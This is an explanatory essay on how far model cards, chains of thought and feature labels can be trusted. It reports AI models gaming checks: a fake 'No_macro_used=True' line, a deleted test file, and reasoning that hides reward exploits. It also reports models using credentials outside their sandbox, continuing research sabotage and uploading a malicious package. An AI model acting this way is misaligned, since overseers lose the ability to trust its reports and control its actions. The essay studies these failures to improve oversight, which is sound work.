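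The problem affects recent cards too. Anthropic tested in more than 1,800 scenarios whether Mythos 5.2 would use credentials or files from outside its sandbox. It did so in 3.1 per cent of them, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). It also voiced suspicion of a test more often than earlier Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. A buyer can't tell from the 3.1 per cent alone how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary work. It would help to have the same score with the model's recognition of tests suppressed, and again with random features suppressed for comparison.

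### What chains of thought leave out

Developers often quote a model's chain of thought in system cards and use other models to scan it for signs of misbehaviour. The model generates this text one token at a time, like the rest of its output. It is not a record of the computation, and it may leave out things that affected the answer.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the options. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a professor favoured the answer. Others gave the model information it shouldn't use, such as code that revealed how a program would grade the question. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought would mention that. The basic score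 is:

faithfulness = switches where the reasoning admits using the hint / all switches to the hinted option

If a hint changed 80 answers and the model's output mentioned using the hint in 20 of those cases, the score would be 25 per cent. The researchers then adjusted the score for answers that would have changed by chance.

"Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" measured how often models' written reasoning mentioned the hints they had used to answer questions. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. For hints involving information the models shouldn't use, the rates fell to 20 and 29 per cent. The researchers also trained models in settings where they could earn rewards by exploiting a flaw. The models learned to exploit it on more than 99 per cent of prompts, but in most of the settings their reasoning mentioned this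 less than 2 per cent of the time.

The hint test is strong evidence because the experimenters know what changed the answer. However, a model can use a hint without writing out any steps. A chain of thought may be more informative when the model can't solve the problem without written steps.

Anthropic compared Mythos Preview's written reasoning with summaries of its activations. In one training episode, the task prohibited macros (small automated scripts). The model used one anyway and added an unused line of code reading "No_macro_used=True". The summaries at those tokens described a trick to mislead a checker, but the model wrote nothing about a checker. In another episode, the model was supposed to fix failing tests without modifying any test files. It deleted one, arguing in its reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying it. Summaries at about a tenth of the tokens mentioned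 grading, but the written reasoning never mentioned it.

These cases are less conclusive than the hint test, because Anthropic didn't check whether the apparent thoughts about grading affected what the model did. The summaries are also written by a model and can contain invented details. In the second case, the sparse autoencoder showed no feature for grading. Anthropic suspects the autoencoder was too small to learn one, and gives more weight to the summaries because grading came up at so many tokens.

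In a separate test, Mythos Preview had to continue work that already contained small acts of sabotage against research. An early version continued the sabotage in 12 per cent of cases and a later one in 7 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its actions were also much more likely to contradict its chain of thought.

A later incident shows how hard it can be to interpret a chain of thought. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public source of most Python software. The model wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Someone reading only the reasoning might conclude that the model had made an honest mistake, but the text doesn't show whether it had, or whether it had registered the evidence and written something else.

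Anthropic has also tested whether a chain of thought contains a hidden code. It had another model paraphrase the reasoning in 11,000 solutions to maths problems by an early version of Opus 4.5, which should destroy any code in the wording. It then trained one copy of the underlying model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. The two copies did about equally well on a maths competition, so the reasoning that helped was very probably readable. This test can't detect anything the model left out of its chain of thought.

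### Whether training rewarded reassuring reasoning

A chain of thought is less trustworthy if it affected the model's rewards during training. If a grading program gives a low score whenever the reasoning includes "I'll delete the failing test", the model could learn to leave the test alone, or to delete it without writing that sentence. Readers of a model card therefore need to know whether the grader had access to the reasoning.

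In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic states that reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, included no rewards or penalties based on the reasoning text. It added this statement on 5 December 2025, 11 days after the card's first recorded corrections, so the original version lacks it. Anthropic also discloses that Opus 4.5 learned at an earlier stage from examples of other models' reasoning. If those models tended to leave things out, Opus 4.5 might have learned to do the same, much as copies of a model picked up a liking for owls from lists of numbers.

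Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several lapses in which Anthropic let the grader see a model's reasoning during training. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an error exposed the reasoning in about 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01 per cent of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, apparently because it was unclear whether avoiding such exposure was a priority.

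The problem continued in later models. According to Webull, an investment platform, Anthropic estimated that exposure affected at least 2.7 per cent of episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and aims to bring the rate below 0.1 per cent. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists the exposure among several failures that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, including one case of training directly on misaligned behaviour.

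Redwood Research suggests that inspecting what the grader received in 100 random episodes would probably have caught the larger error. The chance of finding at least one exposed episode is 1 − (1 − p)^100, where p is the share of episodes exposed. That chance is 99.98 per cent when p is 8 per cent, about 94 per cent when p is 2.7 per cent, about 10 per cent when p is 0.1 per cent, and about 1 per cent when p is 0.01 per cent. Rare errors need an automatic test, such as changing only the reasoning in many episodes and checking whether the reward changes.

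These percentages don't show how much the exposure changed the models' reasoning. The Redwood post's author believes that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do, but doubts that the accidents are the main reason. He suspects that training on a model's final answers also shapes its reasoning, because the model doesn't sharply separate the two. Even if a card truthfully states that the grader never saw the reasoning, training on the answers could still have shaped it.

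### Searching inside a model by label

Researchers can use retrieval to study a model's computation by searching an index of its internal features. The search covers only the features' labels, so the results depend on how those labels were written. To create the labels, researchers usually run a large collection of text through the model and save the passages that activate each feature most strongly. A language model then writes a short label for each feature based on its passages.

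Neuronpedia, a public website, offers this kind of search for features of open models. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, built a similar tool called Monitor for a Llama model. Users can search labels of the model's individual units, called *neurons*, and turn the neurons up or down. In one demonstration, the model wrongly answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Monitor found active neurons with labels about the September 11 attacks and Bible verses, where 9:11 does come after 9:8. The researchers tested whether the Bible neurons were a cause of the error by turning them off, and the model then answered correctly.

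Without such a test, a label can mislead. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) examined which sentences most activated a given neuron in BERT, an early language model, across several collections of text. The top sentences from one collection often shared a clear pattern, but those from another collection shared a different one. A researcher with only one collection could easily have written a confident label that was wrong or incomplete.

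Labelling a feature from only its strongest examples adds to the problem. If a feature is active in a million passages and the labeller reads the top 20, the label is based on 0.002 per cent of them. A better check is to use the label to predict where the feature will be active in new text. Suppose a feature labelled "drug interactions" is active in 200 of 10,000 new passages. If 100 of the 10,000 are about drug interactions and the feature is active in 80 of those, the label's predictions are right for 80 per cent of the passages on its subject, but the label accounts for only 40 per cent of the passages where the feature is active.

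In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Jing Huang and colleagues applied checks of this kind to GPT-4's labels for neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL. Even the labels with the highest confidence scores had high error rates, and there was little evidence that the neurons had the effects their labels implied. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that labels based on the texts that activate a feature often fail to describe how the feature changes the output. Labels based on both the activating texts and the effects on output were better.

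Anthropic's cards contain several examples of the same difficulty:

- In Opus 4.5, a feature labelled "fraud/deception" was also active when a user asked the model to play a customer so that they could practise call-centre work. The model may have been checking whether the role-play was deceptive, or it may have represented it as deceptive. Anthropic couldn't rule out the second explanation.
- In Sonnet 4.5, the feature whose activity rose most over training on the financial crimes test had the label "Sexual/NSFW roleplay", which a person had written. It may respond to role-play more broadly. A search for "financial crime" would probably miss it.
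- In Mythos Preview, strengthening a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" made the model stop searching for passwords and other credentials. Someone who saw the feature active during the search might have assumed that it was driving the behaviour.

Readers can also infer too much about a model's inner life from feature labels. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active when Mythos Preview emptied some files because a bug had left it without a tool to delete them. This shows that the feature responds to this situation as well as to passages about guilt, but not that the model felt guilty or that the feature influenced its choice.

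Anthropic uses features more cautiously when it monitors training. For each feature of concern, software flags transcripts where the feature's activity is in the top 1 per cent of a comparison set. Researchers then discard groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about the feature's concept or writing fiction, and examine the most worrying of the rest by hand.

### Documenting the concepts behind a decision

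Ferreira (2026) argues in *Knowledge Cards* that model cards and datasheets describe behaviour and data but leave out the concepts an AI system uses and the limits of its reasoning. The proposed *Knowledge Card* covers one concept. It sets out the things involved, how they relate, the reasoning that connects them, and when that reasoning stops applying. Every claim has a source, and every term has a fixed definition in an *ontology*, a formal vocabulary for the field. An expert must approve the card, and old versions remain available so that people can explain past decisions.

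Ferreira's main example is an AI agent that monitors wind turbines. When a gearbox starts to vibrate, the agent must decide whether a bearing is failing and whether to send a repair crew. According to the card, vibration above a certain level together with a growing number of metal particles in the oil indicates a damaged bearing. But the card doesn't apply if someone has greased the bearing in the past 48 hours, because greasing makes the vibration reading unreliable. In that case, the agent should refer the decision to a person.

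The card gives the reasoning as a plain description, as a list of signals and thresholds, and as a formal rule that a program can check. These should all lead to the same diagnosis, but in Ferreira's example they don't always. The list requires more than 15 parts per million of metal particles, while the rule requires only that the level is rising. If the vibration is above the limit and growing, and the particles have risen from 8 to 10 parts per million, the readings meet the rule for a damaged bearing but not the list's threshold. The example is only an illustration, and an expert might have caught the mismatch, but it shows that a detailed record can give inconsistent versions of the same reasoning.

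Experts approve a Knowledge Card, and the agent reads it when making a decision, as it would read a retrieved document, so the card also does not record what the model has learned. Ferreira proves that the card's limits override any evidence for a fault, but this guarantee applies to a program that follows the formal rule. A language model that reads the same card could overlook the 48-hour limit, or decide from parametric memory and cite the card afterwards. Ferreira reports early prototypes in energy and pharmaceuticals but no tests of whether agents follow the cards.

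Researchers could test this by editing the card, as Abbas and colleagues edited dates in retrieved passages. Suppose someone greased the bearing 30 hours ago and every other sign points to damage. An agent that follows the card should refer the case to a person. If the researchers shorten the limit to 24 hours, the agent should diagnose a damaged bearing. An agent that makes the same decision both times isn't using the limit, even if it quotes the card in its explanation. The researchers would need many cases, including some where the correct card conflicts with what a model would probably have learned from ordinary manuals.

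Passing that test would show that the card affects the decision, but not that the agent reasons in the steps the card describes. To test the steps, researchers could look for activations that represent recent greasing and suppress them while the agent reads the original card. If the agent then stops referring such cases to a person, but still refers them when random features are suppressed, it probably uses the limit in its computation as the card describes. Researchers would have to repeat this for the vibration level and the metal particles, and again whenever the company replaced the model, because a new model could read the same card and reach its decision through different steps.
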